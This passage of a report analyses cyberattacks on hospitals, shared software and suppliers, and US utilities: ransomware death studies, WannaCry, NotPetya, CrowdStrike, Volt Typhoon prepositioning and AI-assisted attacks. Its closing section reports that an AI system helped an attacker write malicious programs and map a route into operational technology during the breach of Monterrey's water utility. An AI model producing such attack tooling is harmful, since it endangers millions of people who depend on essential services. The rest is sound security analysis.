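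A study of more hospitals found a smaller effect on neighboring ones. *Ransomware Attacks, ED Visits and Inpatient Admissions in Targeted and Nearby Hospitals* (Abouk and Powell, 2024) examined attacks in California between 2014 and 2020. According to HealthDay (2024), the sample included eight attacks that disrupted 15 hospitals, and 355 hospitals that were not attacked. Healthcare Dive reports that emergency visits and admissions at the attacked hospitals fell by more than 8% in the first week and more than 16% in the second. Nearby hospitals had up to 7% more emergency visits, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Hospital ransomware attacks spike volumes at nearby EDs, study finds*.

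The 7 percent increase is about half the one in San Diego. The San Diego attack was unusually long and removed a quarter of the region's inpatient capacity, so both figures may be right for the attacks they describe. Chief Healthcare Executive reports that Abouk and Powell found no statistically significant change in admissions at nearby hospitals, although emergency departments there were busier.

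### Deaths in the attacked hospitals

The largest study of patient deaths during ransomware attacks on hospitals is *Hacked to Pieces?* (Neprash, McGlave and Nikpay, 2026), published in an economics journal. It matched a database of ransomware attacks from 2016 to 2021 with claims from Medicare, the federal insurance program that mainly covers people aged 65 and older. The number of patients fell by 17% to 24% during the first week of an attack and recovered within three weeks. Among patients already in the hospital when the attack began, in-hospital deaths rose by 34% to 38%. These figures are from the paper's abstract, reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *The Effects of Ransomware Attacks on Hospitals and Patients* (2026).

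Such an effect is hard to measure because patients who are still in the hospital are sicker, on average, than those who have already gone home. A simple comparison of the two groups would therefore attribute some deaths to the attack that illness would have caused anyway. To correct for this, Neprash and colleagues made the same comparison, around the same dates, at hospitals without an attack. They used 148 attacked hospitals and 873 similar ones in the same states but in different hospital regions, so that patients leaving an attacked hospital would not distort the comparison group. They then subtracted the gap between the two patient groups at the comparison hospitals from the gap at the attacked ones. As a check, they repeated the calculation with hospitals that were attacked only later.

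There were 1.27 extra deaths per 100 patients in the first comparison and 1.40 in the second, against a normal death rate of about 3.7 per 100. The uncertainty is considerable, as the standard error in the first comparison implies a 95% range of roughly 0.4 to 2.1. The estimate falls only slightly, to 1.15, when the researchers leave out the two largest attacks, so those attacks do not explain the result. The timing of attacks also seems close to random, since none of the ten hospital characteristics the researchers tested, including patient numbers and earlier death rates, predicted it.

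The hospital attacks killed an estimated 69 to 76 Medicare patients over six years, about one a month, according to *Unveiling Patient-Level Harms and At-Risk Clinical Groups During Hospital Cyberattacks* (Straw, Kumar and colleagues, 2026), a review of 59 studies. Dividing that estimate by the increase in the death rate implies that only about 5,400 of the patients studied were already in an attacked hospital when the attack began. The estimate excludes younger patients, people with private Medicare plans, anyone admitted after the attack began and anyone whose ambulance went to another hospital. The real number of deaths is therefore probably higher, but nobody has a good estimate of how much.

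How long an attack lasts probably matters too. An earlier study of the 2017 WannaCry outbreak, which defenders halted within a day, found no increase in deaths in British hospitals.

### Did patients die in the neighboring hospitals?

Neprash and colleagues found no statistically significant increase in deaths at hospitals near the attacked ones. For hospitals in the same region, they estimated 0.13 extra deaths per 100 patients, about a tenth of the effect at attacked hospitals. For the nearest hospital, the estimate was close to zero, but so uncertain that an increase of nearly one death per 100 patients would still fit the data.

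This test covers patients who were already in the neighboring hospital when the attack began, so it shows whether crowding harmed them but not what happened to people who arrived later in diverted ambulances. An earlier draft by McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay also checked patients admitted to neighboring hospitals during the first week and again found no increase. That is some reassurance about diverted patients, but it does not contradict the San Diego results on cardiac arrest, because 22 cardiac arrests would hardly affect an average across all of a hospital's admissions.

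The evidence that ransomware attacks send patients to other hospitals is much stronger than the evidence that patients die there as a result. McGlave and colleagues found that attacked hospitals received 26% fewer emergency patients by ambulance, while total emergency visits in the surrounding hospital market did not change. Nearby hospitals must have taken almost all of the missing patients. Only about 4% of American hospitals were attacked with ransomware between 2016 and 2021, but the researchers estimate in their draft that the attacks affected one in four hospital markets.

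Ransomware attacks on hospitals reach far more people than they seriously hurt. Everyone in San Diego County had fewer working hospitals for four weeks, but most didn't need one in that time. Of those who did, many waited ten minutes longer or went home untreated, and a few may have died as a result.

### A chain, a country and a city's laboratory

San Diego coped partly because hospitals with about three quarters of the region's patients still had working computers. The amount of spare capacity left nearby depends on the kind of organization the attackers hit.

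Ascension, a Catholic hospital chain, had about 140 hospitals in 19 states and Washington, D.C., when ransomware struck it in May 2024. Hospitals hundreds of miles apart lost their electronic records at the same time because they shared the same systems. About three weeks after the attack, some Ascension hospitals in Indiana and Tennessee were still sending some emergency patients elsewhere, according to *Chief Healthcare Executive*. An attack on a chain affects many states but usually disables only some of the hospitals in each, so patients can go to a competitor.

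Two earlier attacks on hospital chains show that distance does little to limit this kind of failure. According to Dameff and colleagues, one in September 2020 affected more than 200 facilities across the United States and cost the company $67 million. During a 2022 attack on CommonSpirit Health, emergency nurses in Silverdale, Washington, reportedly called 911 because they had more patients than they could handle. The effects of the Colonial shutdown stopped well short of the West Coast, but hospital attacks have repeatedly affected people there, in San Diego, elsewhere in California, and in Washington State.

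In May 2021, a week after Colonial's shutdown, ransomware struck Ireland's Health Service Executive, which provides public health care to a country of about five million people. The attack disabled all clinical and non-clinical systems, according to *Cybersecurity as it relates to perfusion*. As at Colonial, part of the damage came from the response, because the health service switched off its systems to contain the attack. Patients often could not turn to another public hospital, because it had lost its computers too.

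Radiotherapy is given in a series of timed doses, and an interruption gives the surviving tumor cells time to multiply. Straw and colleagues describe a study of five Irish patients whose treatment the attack interrupted. These cases show that such an attack can endanger patients, but they cannot show how many lost their chance of a cure, which might take years to become clear.

Attackers can disrupt hospitals by attacking a supplier. In June 2024, ransomware disabled the systems of Synnovis, which analyzes blood samples for hospitals and family doctors in southeast London. Most of the hospitals' own computers were unaffected, but doctors could no longer get many test results in time, so they canceled operations and transfusions. Straw and colleagues cite reports of 170 cases of patient harm and one confirmed death.

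Most of the harm was in one part of London, but some of it spread through the blood supply. A hospital that cannot quickly match a patient's blood has to use type O, which is safe for almost anyone in an emergency. London's hospitals used so much of it that the health service appealed for type O donors across England. An attack on a supplier with customers nationwide can do much wider damage, as the 2024 attack on the American payments company Change Healthcare did.

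The 170 cases in London cannot be compared directly with the Medicare deaths. British officials counted individual incidents that staff had reported, so better record-keeping alone can make an attack look worse. The American researchers estimated deaths from differences in death rates, without knowing which patients the attacks had killed.

### Who suffers most

Straw and colleagues identify two groups of patients at particular risk. One needs treatment within minutes or hours, for example after a stroke, a cardiac arrest or a serious injury. The other, which includes people with cancer or diabetes, depends on digital systems for continuing treatment and can decline quickly without it. At one cancer center, visits for drug infusions initially fell by 63% and all outpatient visits by 41%. The review reports that Neprash and colleagues found larger increases in deaths among patients in intensive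 care and those with several illnesses.

The review is better evidence of what can go wrong than of how often it does. It lists 316 kinds or cases of harm, 184 of them from Reddit posts. A clinician checked that each post was relevant but could not check whether it was true. Some posts describe deaths that staff blamed on broken paging systems or fetal monitors. The posts are useful leads because several hospital workers said they had been discouraged from reporting problems, but they cannot be used to estimate the death toll.

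The danger to a patient depends on location as well as illness. *What happens to rural hospitals during a ransomware attack?* (2024) uses Medicare data to compare attacks in rural and urban areas. The nearest hospital not under attack was four to seven times as far from an attacked rural hospital as from an attacked urban one, in both distance and travel time. A heart attack patient in San Diego might go less than a mile farther, but one in a remote county could die before reaching the next hospital.

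In the first week of a ransomware attack, emergency visits fell by 10% at rural hospitals and 19% at urban ones. Rural patients may have kept coming because they had nowhere else to go, in which case they were treated at a hospital working without its computers. Outpatient visits fell more at rural hospitals, by 35% compared with 22% at urban ones, and some of those patients probably went without care.

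The effects may also outlast the attack. A rural hospital with weak finances might cut services after losing several weeks of income, and its patients would then have to travel farther for care even after its computers were restored. A $2.4 million federally funded project led by Neprash will investigate this but has no results yet (McDill, 2026, *New study to examine the effects of ransomware attacks*).

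## Attacks and faults that spread through shared software and suppliers

When ransomware stopped Synnovis from testing blood, every hospital that relied on it lost that service on the same day. This was a common-cause failure, because the hospitals shared a supplier. The largest failures of this kind have hit computers on several continents within hours, and no blackout could spread that widely.

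### How one fault reaches many places

A common-cause failure starts when thousands of otherwise unrelated organizations buy the same product, often because it is the best or cheapest available. Later, an attacker finds a flaw in it, or the supplier sends out a bad update or shuts down. Whatever disables one copy can disable the rest, because every copy has the same flaw or depends on the same supplier. All the customers then need help at once from the few people who know how to repair the product.

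Distance therefore does not protect a firm that uses the affected software or supplier. A firm on the other side of the world may fail while its neighbor, which bought from a competing supplier, is unaffected.

Sharing a product can make failures worse even if it doesn't make them more frequent. Suppose a region has ten hospitals, and each one's records system fails on one day in 1,000. If the systems are unrelated, the chance that all ten fail on the same day is (1/1,000)^10, or effectively zero. If all ten use one company's system and it fails for everyone at once, the chance is 1 in 1,000, or about once every three years. The average loss is 3.65 hospital-days a year in both cases. But when Scripps lost its computers, patients in San Diego could go to other hospitals, whereas in a shared failure no hospital in the region would have working computers.

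Even a little sharing raises the risk of simultaneous failure. Reliability engineers call the fraction of failures that have a shared cause the "beta factor". With a beta factor of 0.1, nine in ten failures are local, but the chance of losing all ten hospitals on a given day is still about 0.1 × 1/1,000, or once every 27 years.

### WannaCry and NotPetya

In May 2017, ransomware called WannaCry copied itself from computer to computer through a flaw in Microsoft Windows. Europol, the European Union's police agency, counted more than 200,000 victims in at least 150 countries. Microsoft had released a fix two months earlier, so the outbreak mainly reached organizations that had not installed it.

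Britain's National Health Service was among the victims, although the attackers had not specifically targeted it. *Cybersecurity as it relates to perfusion* reports 50 affected hospitals, almost 20,000 canceled appointments and a cost of £92 million. Dameff and colleagues report more than 80 affected hospitals, as well as diverted ambulances and delayed cancer care. The higher count may include hospitals that disconnected their computers as a precaution.

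NotPetya followed in June. The attackers hid it in an update to an accounting program that companies in Ukraine used for their taxes. It could spread from a multinational's Ukrainian office through the company's network to its offices in other countries. The Danish shipping company Maersk had to stop work at several of its port terminals, including one in Los Angeles, and took about ten days to rebuild its computer systems. The White House put the total damage at more than $10 billion. The American case against six Russian military intelligence officers covers NotPetya as well as the Ukrainian blackouts.

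### Satellite modems and German wind turbines

On February 24, 2022, as Russia invaded Ukraine, attackers disabled tens of thousands of modems on KA-SAT, a satellite network that provides broadband across Europe. Viasat, which owns the network, says in its *KA-SAT Network cyber attack overview* (2022) that the attackers broke into the system that manages the modems and used it to send them destructive commands. Large numbers of modems across much of Europe dropped off the network over about 45 minutes.

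CCDCOE's *Viasat KA-SAT attack (2022)* cites a European Union count of at least 27,000 affected devices, with customers in Poland, Germany, France, Britain and the Czech Republic among the victims. The attackers probably wanted to disrupt Ukrainian military communications. British, American and European authorities blamed Russia, which denies carrying out such attacks.

The attack also cut the maintenance link to 5,800 wind turbines in central Europe, mostly in Germany. Their combined capacity was 11 gigawatts, about nine times that of the wind and solar farms attacked in Poland in 2025. The manufacturer, Enercon, explained in a statement carried by Evwind that the turbines kept generating and that grid operators could still control their output, so the accounts that describe them as offline are misleading. Enercon could no longer monitor or reset the turbines remotely, so technicians had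 to drive to any that developed a fault.

Reconnecting the turbines was slow because many wind farms had no backup link and needed new hardware. By April 19, nearly eight weeks after the attack, Enercon had restored the link to more than 95% of them, according to Evwind's *Over 95 per cent of wind turbines back online*. Thousands of broadband customers were still offline in May.

If the average modem was out of use for 30 days, which is only a guess, customers lost about 19 million customer-hours of internet service. That is 14 times the upper figure for the 2015 blackout in Ukraine, though for most people losing electricity in December is worse than losing internet service. There is no reliable estimate of the cost.

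The attack hit one group of mostly residential customers, while airlines and government users that Viasat managed directly on the same satellite kept their service. Dividing customers among separately managed networks can therefore limit a common-cause failure, much as converter stations limit a blackout.

### Change Healthcare, 2024

Change Healthcare passes claims and payments between American doctors, pharmacies and insurers. It handled about half of all US medical claims, for around 900,000 physicians, 33,000 pharmacies and 5,500 hospitals, according to Insurance Journal (2024). On February 21, 2024, ransomware locked its computers, and its owner, UnitedHealth Group, disconnected it from everyone else.

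The company's chief executive told senators in *Testimony of Andrew Witty* (2024) that there was no evidence that the malware had spread beyond Change. Hospitals' own computers still worked, but many hospitals could no longer get paid, and pharmacists had to submit claims by hand. By March 7, fifteen days after the attack, 99% of pharmacies could process claims again. Most of Change's systems were back by late April.

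The American Hospital Association surveyed nearly 1,000 hospitals that March. According to its *Change Healthcare Cyberattack Underscores Urgent Need to Strengthen Cyber Preparedness*, 74% reported a direct effect on patient care and 33% reported losing access to more than half of their revenue. The association represents hospitals and was in a public dispute with UnitedHealth at the time. The "direct effect" also includes delays in getting an insurer's approval, so the 74% does not measure physical harm.

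The attack also exposed the personal data of about 193 million people, according to AAFP's *Change Healthcare cyberattack and outage* (2024), a guide for family doctors. Not all of them lost care, and many probably noticed nothing until a letter arrived. The attack cost UnitedHealth $3.09 billion in 2024, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *The financial toll of the Change Healthcare hack*. That figure excludes the losses of hospitals and doctors.

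### The CrowdStrike update, July 2024

The most sudden of these failures was an accident on July 19, 2024, when the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers around the world. These were less than 1% of all Windows machines (Doan and Day, 2024, *The worst IT catastrophe ever hit less than 1% of all Microsoft*). The percentage understates the disruption because CrowdStrike sells mainly to large organizations such as airlines, banks and hospitals, where one crashed computer can hold up hundreds of people.

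CrowdStrike withdrew the update in less than 90 minutes. But computers that kept crashing often could not download the fix, so staff had to repair many of them by hand. Airlines canceled thousands of flights and had largely recovered by the next day, according to TechCentral.ie's *Microsoft says less than 1% of its systems affected by CrowdStrike failure* (2024), though TechTarget reports that disruption continued into the following week. The insurance firm Parametrix estimated that the Fortune 500, the largest American companies, lost $5.4 billion, not counting Microsoft.

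China uses Windows widely but largely escaped the CrowdStrike outage, because few organizations there were CrowdStrike customers. An attacker who gained control of a similar update system could cause a worse failure, for example by erasing data. The accident shows how far such an attack could spread but is little help in estimating how long recovery would take.

### Supermarket refrigerators, autumn 2026

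Overnight on October 11, 2026, hackers took over refrigeration controllers at about 700 sites in France, mostly supermarkets, and turned up the temperature. Food spoiled, and at least 15 fires broke out as units overheated. French agencies blamed Shahid Kaveh, a hacking unit of Iran's Revolutionary Guards, according to a Reuters story in The Straits Times, *France accuses Iran of being behind supermarket refrigerator hacks*. One supermarket owner guessed that the national cost could reach tens of millions of euros. The hackers also attacked several small hydroelectric plants, with effects that the French cybersecurity agency called "moderate", according to an NPR story on Montana Public Radio's site, *France accuses Iran of cyber 'sabotage' in fridge attacks* (2026). Iran called the accusation "baseless and hostile", according to Information Age's *Routers, home appliances at risk after fridge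 hacks, warns EU*.

A second wave on November 2 hit more than 115 stores, according to Abasto's *FBI Warns of Supermarket Freezer Hacks, Urges 8 Fixes*. Infosecurity Magazine's *Cyber-Attack on Refrigeration Systems Hits Supermarkets Across Europe* (2026) lists nine affected countries, from Portugal to Finland. The wave also changed the temperature in cold rooms at three sites of France's national blood service. Alarms alerted staff in time, and the service reported no loss of blood (Martin, 2026, *French blood service hit by Europe-wide cyberattacks on refrigeration*). Reuters could not establish whether the same hackers were behind both waves.

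There is no evidence that the hackers used AI. Paul Chichester, director of operations at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, said "this wasn't an AI attack" in *European supermarket fridges got hacked. Again. Here's what to know* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by The Korea Times. The controllers were often obsolete, and some were open to the internet with their default passwords. AI could still make such attacks easier. The security firm Claroty said it had found flaws in the same manufacturers' devices weeks earlier and could exploit them in less than 30 minutes with a common AI tool.

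Even among stores with similar equipment, exposure depended on how it was set up. All 23 affected stores in the Swedish chain ICA had connected their refrigeration outside the chain's central network, a spokesperson said in TechCentral.ie's *European authorities probe ongoing attacks targeting grocery refrigerators*. In France, the finance minister said the October attack had affected about 700 of roughly 10,000 supermarkets. The share of supermarkets affected was a little below 7%, because the 700 sites included butchers and food factories. Most shoppers could therefore go to another store.

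### Which essential services stopped?

| Case | Who was affected | How long | What stopped | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WannaCry, 2017 | Over 200,000 victims in at least 150 countries | Days in British hospitals | Some appointments and operations | £92 million for the NHS |
| NotPetya, 2017 | Companies worldwide, many with offices in Ukraine | About 10 days at Maersk | Some ports and shipping | Over $10 billion |
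| Viasat, 2022 | At least 27,000 modems across Europe | Days to over two months | Satellite internet | Unknown |
| Change Healthcare, 2024 | Doctors, pharmacies and hospitals across the US | 15 days for most pharmacies, about two months for most systems | Claims and payments, some approvals for care | $3.09 billion for the owner |
| CrowdStrike, 2024 | 8.5 million computers worldwide | A day to over a week | Flights, some health and government services | $5.4 billion for the Fortune 500 |
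| Refrigerators, 2026 | About 700 French sites, then over 115 stores in other countries | Hours to days | Refrigeration in some stores | Perhaps tens of millions of euros in France |

None of these failures caused a widespread loss of electricity or running water. Health care suffered most, because canceled operations and late approvals can harm patients even when hospitals stay open. Most of the computers that failed handled information, and the wind turbines could run without theirs. The refrigerator breach was more dangerous because the hackers had reached the controllers that set the temperature. A built-in limit that prevented anyone from heating a freezer to 50°C would have avoided much of the damage, regardless of the password.

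This suggests that the most widely shared products tend not to directly control the machinery that keeps people alive. That may change because companies keep connecting physical equipment to the internet to save money.

### Are rich regions more exposed?

A rich region has more computers and relies on more outside companies, so it has more to lose when a shared product fails. CrowdStrike's update could not have stopped an airline that checked in passengers on paper. American pharmacies struggled in 2024 because they normally settle insurance claims electronically, through very few companies.

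However, wealth also pays for better security. In *Who Pays?*, a commentary for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, Surnow argues that criminals prefer rich targets, but that small firms and firms outside the United States may suffer the heaviest losses from AI-powered attacks because they have less money for security and may not get access to the best AI models for defense. This is a forecast, but the refrigerator attacks fit it fairly well. Many of the victims were independent shops, and researchers found nearly 13,000 refrigeration systems exposed to the internet in 99 countries, particularly Italy and Greece, according to ITPro's *‘A freezer should never accept an instruction to heat to 50°C’*. Neither is among the richest countries in Europe. Regions that can afford to connect their equipment but not to maintain it may be worst off.

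The usual reply is that rich regions recover faster. The response to the Change Healthcare attack supports this, since few countries could have produced as much help so quickly. Experts from Google, Microsoft and Amazon were on their way to Change's command center that afternoon, and Witty said the team rebuilt in weeks what would normally have taken many months. UnitedHealth also lent health care providers about $9 billion to keep them operating.

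Germany is also rich, but its wind turbines went weeks without a maintenance link because the modems in thousands of turbines could not be replaced immediately, even with money available. These are single cases, and a proper test would compare recovery times in rich and poor countries after the same failure. Damage varied widely even within the United States, where the hospital association found that the harm from the Change attack depended on a hospital's cash reserves and whether it had a second supplier.

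## State hackers' hidden access to United States utilities

Hackers can break into a utility without disrupting it and keep hidden access so that they can disrupt it later, a practice known as prepositioning. US agencies say that a group working for the Chinese government has done this for years at American utilities, transport operators and telecommunications companies.

### What the agencies reported about Volt Typhoon

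Microsoft and the governments of the United States, Australia, Canada, New Zealand and Britain first described the group, Volt Typhoon, in May 2023. According to TRT World's *US, allies, Microsoft allege attacks by China-backed cyber actor*, Microsoft said the group had been active since mid-2021 and had targeted infrastructure in Guam, a Pacific island with major US military bases. Microsoft judged with moderate confidence that the hackers wanted to be able to cut communications between the United States and Asia in a crisis.

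CISA's February 2024 advisory *PRC State-Sponsored Actors Compromise and Maintain Persistent Access to U.S. Critical Infrastructure*, written with the National Security Agency, the FBI and others, confirmed that Chinese state-sponsored hackers had broken into communications, energy, transportation and water organizations on the US mainland and beyond it, including in Guam. The hackers had kept access to some of the networks for at least five years. Some victims were small organizations that served larger ones or important places.

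The agencies inferred the hackers' motive from their behavior. The hackers took passwords and learned how each network was laid out, then did little except return over several years for newer passwords. They also tested whether they could get from office computers into operational technology. The agencies concluded with high confidence that the group was preparing to disrupt physical services. This explains the behavior better than ordinary espionage, in which spies usually look for documents to copy. But the behavior doesn't show whether China would ever order the disruption, since a map of a water system is useful to military planners even if they haven't decided to act on it.

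### China's denials

China denies responsibility. In the Foreign Ministry's *Spokesperson’s Remarks on Report Revealing Truths of US Hyping up* (2024), spokesperson Mao Ning called Volt Typhoon "an international ransomware group" and accused American agencies and security companies of framing China to win bigger budgets and contracts. Mao also said the United States had planted its own hidden access in internet equipment. DGAP, a German foreign policy institute, found that an April 2024 Chinese report had misrepresented two companies' research to support the ransomware claim. The hackers also stayed quiet for years, which is hard to reconcile with ransomware because criminals have to reveal themselves to collect a ransom.

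In April 2025 The Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese officials had come close to admitting responsibility for the intrusions at ports, water utilities and airports. At a secret meeting in Geneva the previous December, they had linked the intrusions to American support for Taiwan. The remarks were "indirect and somewhat ambiguous", according to a former US official (quoted in Schneier, *China Sort of Admits to Being Behind Volt Typhoon*, 2025), but most of the American delegation took them as an admission and a warning. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs called the story "complete disinformation" and complained of American cyberattacks on China's infrastructure (*Foreign Ministry Spokesperson's Remarks on U.S. Media's Distorted and False Report*, 2025).

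An ambiguous remark retold by unnamed Americans is modest evidence of who gained the hidden access, and weaker than the joint findings of several governments. If the account is accurate, the remark is more useful as evidence of motive, because such access can deter the United States from defending Taiwan only if American officials know about it.

### Two towns in Massachusetts

Littleton Electric Light and Water Departments supplies electricity to Littleton and Boxborough, two towns with about 15,000 residents combined. Volt Typhoon was in its network from February 2023 until at least that November, when the FBI warned the utility, according to CyberInsider. The utility had begun installing monitoring software from Dragos in August, but the firm's analysts had not yet started searching the network for intruders.

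Dragos reports in its case study that its analysts then found the hackers moving between computers "close to" the operational technology. The hackers had collected information about those systems but no sensitive customer data. They were inside a small utility's computer network, and there is no public evidence that they could have cut off anyone's power. The headline of SecurityWeek's *China’s Volt Typhoon Hackers Dwelled in US Electric Grid for 300 Days* makes the intrusion sound much more dramatic than that.

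It is unclear how close the hackers came to reaching the utility's operational technology. MITRE's *Dark Reading*, a summary of a trade press article, says the separation between the utility's networks kept them out. But Dragos lists mixed office and operational traffic on one network among the utility's earlier problems, and the utility changed the layout afterward, so the separation was probably weaker than the summary suggests.

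Littleton, Massachusetts, a town of 10,000 people, is a strange target for anyone planning a war over Taiwan. The hackers may have broken in simply because they could, using a firewall flaw that was already a year old. They may also have wanted to study equipment that larger utilities use. The case became public because the utility agreed to appear in a security company's promotional material, and a large utility might have had more reason to keep quiet. We therefore can't conclude from this case that most of the victims are small utilities, although some are.

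### Warnings and discoveries in 2026

The US intelligence agencies' 2025 threat assessment, quoted by MeriTalk, described a Chinese campaign to prepare "attacks during crisis or conflict" and named Volt Typhoon. The 2026 edition did not name the group. In its analysis *2026 US Annual Threat Assessment*, the British research institute BISI calls this a significant omission.

Alexander Fitzsimmons, the acting undersecretary of energy, also warned that hackers had probably already entered infrastructure companies' office networks and were waiting to attack (McDonnell, 2026, *US grid grows more vulnerable to cyberattacks*). He was particularly worried about small rural utilities that supply military bases and may have only one employee to defend their networks against a foreign government. In June the acting head of CISA called major infrastructure disruptions inevitable (Geller, 2026, *Major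 critical infrastructure disruptions are inevitable, acting CISA chief says*). Neither official published a count of affected utilities.

Dragos described deeper, more alarming access. Its head, Robert Lee, told reporters in February that during 2025 the group had been "getting inside the control loop" at American utilities, meaning the systems that manage physical processes. He said everything the group learned there was useful only for disruption or destruction, according to press coverage reposted by SoylentNews. The 2024 advisory had described only one confirmed case in which the hackers moved into a control system. If Lee is right, they have made considerable progress since then. But Lee has a commercial interest in the threat, and the coverage gives neither the names nor the number of the utilities.

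The best evidence of the campaign's breadth is *Silent Train* (2026), an October report by Black Lotus Labs, the security research team at the telecommunications company Lumen. It describes three years of tracking the hijacked routers and other devices that Volt Typhoon uses to hide the origin of its traffic. The researchers notified hundreds of victims, including water, energy, rail and aviation organizations. Hawaii, California and Texas were the most frequent targets. Separately, two unnamed people told the news site Nextgov that several utilities had dealt with problems related to Volt Typhoon over the past year, according to The Vanguard USA's *Black Lotus Labs details Volt Typhoon's Silent Train network* (2026).

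Some Chinese hackers found in utilities are spying rather than preparing to cause a blackout. In August, US officials seized internet domains used by another group, QTFY, whose targets included utility companies and the Energy Department. The officials described the group's operation as espionage, according to CyberScoop's *Officials disrupt Chinese espionage operation that hit multiple federal agencies*. Early on, an intrusion for spying may look the same as one meant to prepare an attack, and a government can later use the information it collects to carry out an attack.

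### From hidden access to an outage

A hacker in a utility's office network still has to get into the operational technology, work out what each device does and find a way to keep operators from quickly undoing the damage. The hacker can also lose access if the utility changes its passwords, replaces a router or discovers the intrusion.

An invented example shows how much these steps matter. Suppose hackers have access to the office networks of 300 utilities, each as large as Littleton's. Together the utilities serve 4.5 million people, about as many as lost power in Texas in 2021. If the hackers can reach the equipment at one utility in five, 60 utilities remain. If the access still works at half of those on the day of the attack, the result is:

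- 300 × 1/5 × 1/2 = 30 utilities
- 30 × 15,000 = 450,000 people

This is a tenth of the original number, and roughly the number of people who lost power in Ukraine in 2015, if each meter there served two people. The two fractions are guesses, and even the hackers may not know the real ones until they attempt an attack.

The number of known intrusions is a minimum. Littleton learned of its intruders from the FBI, and other victims may have had no such warning. *A breakthrough for the group on the trail of Chinese hackers* (McLaughlin, 2026) reports that Volt Typhoon routes its traffic through up to six hijacked devices or virtual networks and never takes the same path twice. The hackers can build a new path in less than two minutes, and they remove their traces. The lead researcher, Michael Horka, therefore warned that the findings were not "a complete census" (Kapko, 2026, *Researchers uncover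 Volt Typhoon’s covert, ephemeral network*).

The hackers entered or targeted at least hundreds of organizations over three years, but they may be able to disrupt fewer today. Many of the victims are universities, defense contractors and IT firms, and some have presumably removed the intruders. However, Volt Typhoon repeatedly targeted companies that manage other firms' computers, and an intrusion at one of them might let the hackers disrupt many of its customers at once.

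Most recorded attacks hit one organization or a few, and each revealed the access the attacker had used. Prepositioning could also lead to larger, simultaneous attacks. An attacker with access to many utilities would have a strong reason to disrupt them all at once, because the first outage would prompt the others to look for intruders. The closest precedents are the attacks on three Ukrainian companies within half an hour in 2015 and on about 30 Polish sites in one day in 2025.

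Thirty small outages at once would be harder to repair than thirty spread over a year, because utilities normally lend each other crews and experts. Knake adds that most experts think American grid operators would struggle to switch to manual control, which is how the Ukrainians restored power. Even so, access to many small utilities is not evidence that anyone could carry out the much larger coordinated attacks on power plants that insurers have modeled.

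### Does fear of retaliation prevent attacks?

China may have held back from using its access because it fears the response. Knake expected Americans to demand a forceful reply to a major attack on the grid, probably including military action. He also expected the government to be confident within weeks about who was responsible. A peacetime blackout would therefore risk war for little gain, and it would use up access that might be more valuable in wartime.

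The lack of attacks fits this argument, but it could also be that the hackers were unable to attack, which probably explains much of Russia's record. The head of the National Security Agency told Congress in 2014 that China and a few other countries probably could shut down the US grid. He said this before the first known blackout caused by hackers, and nobody has tested his judgment.

Fear of retaliation has evidently not stopped governments from gaining access. The United States responded to QTFY by seizing domains and publishing technical warnings, and Volt Typhoon was already building its new network when the FBI dismantled an earlier one. One reason for this mild response, Knake explains, is that the United States might lose the ability to use cyberattacks in a war if it treated reconnaissance as a hostile act and limited its own, because the attacks take so long to prepare.

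The main objection is that a war would remove much of this restraint. If American and Chinese forces were already fighting over Taiwan, the threat of military action would no longer deter China from attacking a power company. Each side might still spare the other's cities to protect its own, but it would have less reason to spare bases and ports. Russia's wartime attack on a Ukrainian substation fits this pattern. The attacks linked to Iran in 2026 also suggest that some governments will take more risks than China.

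A government could also disrupt utilities in peacetime through miscalculation. Knake describes several reasons a government might cause a limited outage, such as to distract the United States during a military move elsewhere or to punish it for sanctions. The attacker might wrongly expect to remain anonymous, and the damage could be much greater than intended because health and safety systems also need electricity. Some control systems are so fragile that an intruder could break them just by exploring them.

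Restraint therefore gives reasonable protection against a deliberate, large attack in peacetime, but much less in a war, which US agencies think Volt Typhoon is preparing for.

### Military bases, ports or cities

The likely targets depend on what the attacker wants. A government trying to delay American forces would choose bases, ports and the utilities that supply them. The hackers' attention to Guam and Hawaii supports this military explanation. California and Texas are the two most populous states and would probably rank high on any list of victims, but Hawaii has fewer than 1.5 million people, so its population is less likely to explain why it was targeted. Knake suggests that bases could generate their own electricity, which would remove one reason to attack the grid.

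Such an attack could greatly affect a war while reaching relatively few people. Guam has about 150,000 residents, and its grid isn't connected to any other, so a blackout could cover the whole island but could not spread to the mainland. An attack on the mainland could spread farther. In the 2024 advisory, Canada's cybersecurity agency rated the direct threat to Canadian infrastructure as lower than the threat to American infrastructure, but said that disruption in the United States would probably affect Canada too.

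A government trying to cause panic or turn Americans against a war would choose large cities, where one outage reaches far more people. Attacking a city would also risk a stronger response, so cities are more likely targets after a war has escalated than at the beginning. Hackers could cause an accident during reconnaissance wherever they have access, including in a town like Littleton.

Military and civilian targets are often in the same place. San Diego's naval base is in a city of about 1.4 million people, and Honolulu is a few miles from Pearl Harbor. An attacker interested only in ships could still black out nearby homes. California is among the main targets, but that does not show which Californians are most at risk, because the state has naval bases and the country's busiest container ports as well as Silicon Valley.

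## What AI has changed in attacks on utilities

AI can help an attacker attack a utility with less skill, attack it in less time, or attack more utilities at once. Lower skill requirements mainly increase the number of attackers. A waterworks that serves 1,700 people serves the same number whether the attacker is a beginner or an expert. Saving time makes the same attack happen sooner. Only the ability to attack more utilities at once directly widens the reach of a single campaign.

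A group that saves time by using AI can spend it on more targets. Suppose five hackers each need 20 days to prepare an attack on one small utility, and they have 100 days before someone discovers them. They can prepare 25 attacks. If AI cuts the work to 2 days per utility, they can prepare 250. If each utility serves 1,700 people, the campaign would reach 425,000 people instead of 42,500.

That is still less than a tenth of the roughly five million people who depend on the water utility of Monterrey, Mexico. An attacker using AI got into that utility's office network in January 2026. Lower skill requirements could therefore widen an attack's reach indirectly, by letting hackers break into far larger utilities than they otherwise could.

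### The attempt on Monterrey's water supply

The intrusion was part of a campaign between December 2025 and February 2026 in which an unknown attacker stole data from several Mexican government organizations. Gambit Security recovered the attacker's files and asked Dragos to help examine those concerning the utility. Dragos' *AI in the Breach* describes more than 350 of them, mostly malicious programs written by AI. The figure of five million people comes from Expert Insights' *Anthropic’s Claude Helped Adversary Map OT Path During Mexican Water Utility Breach* (2026).

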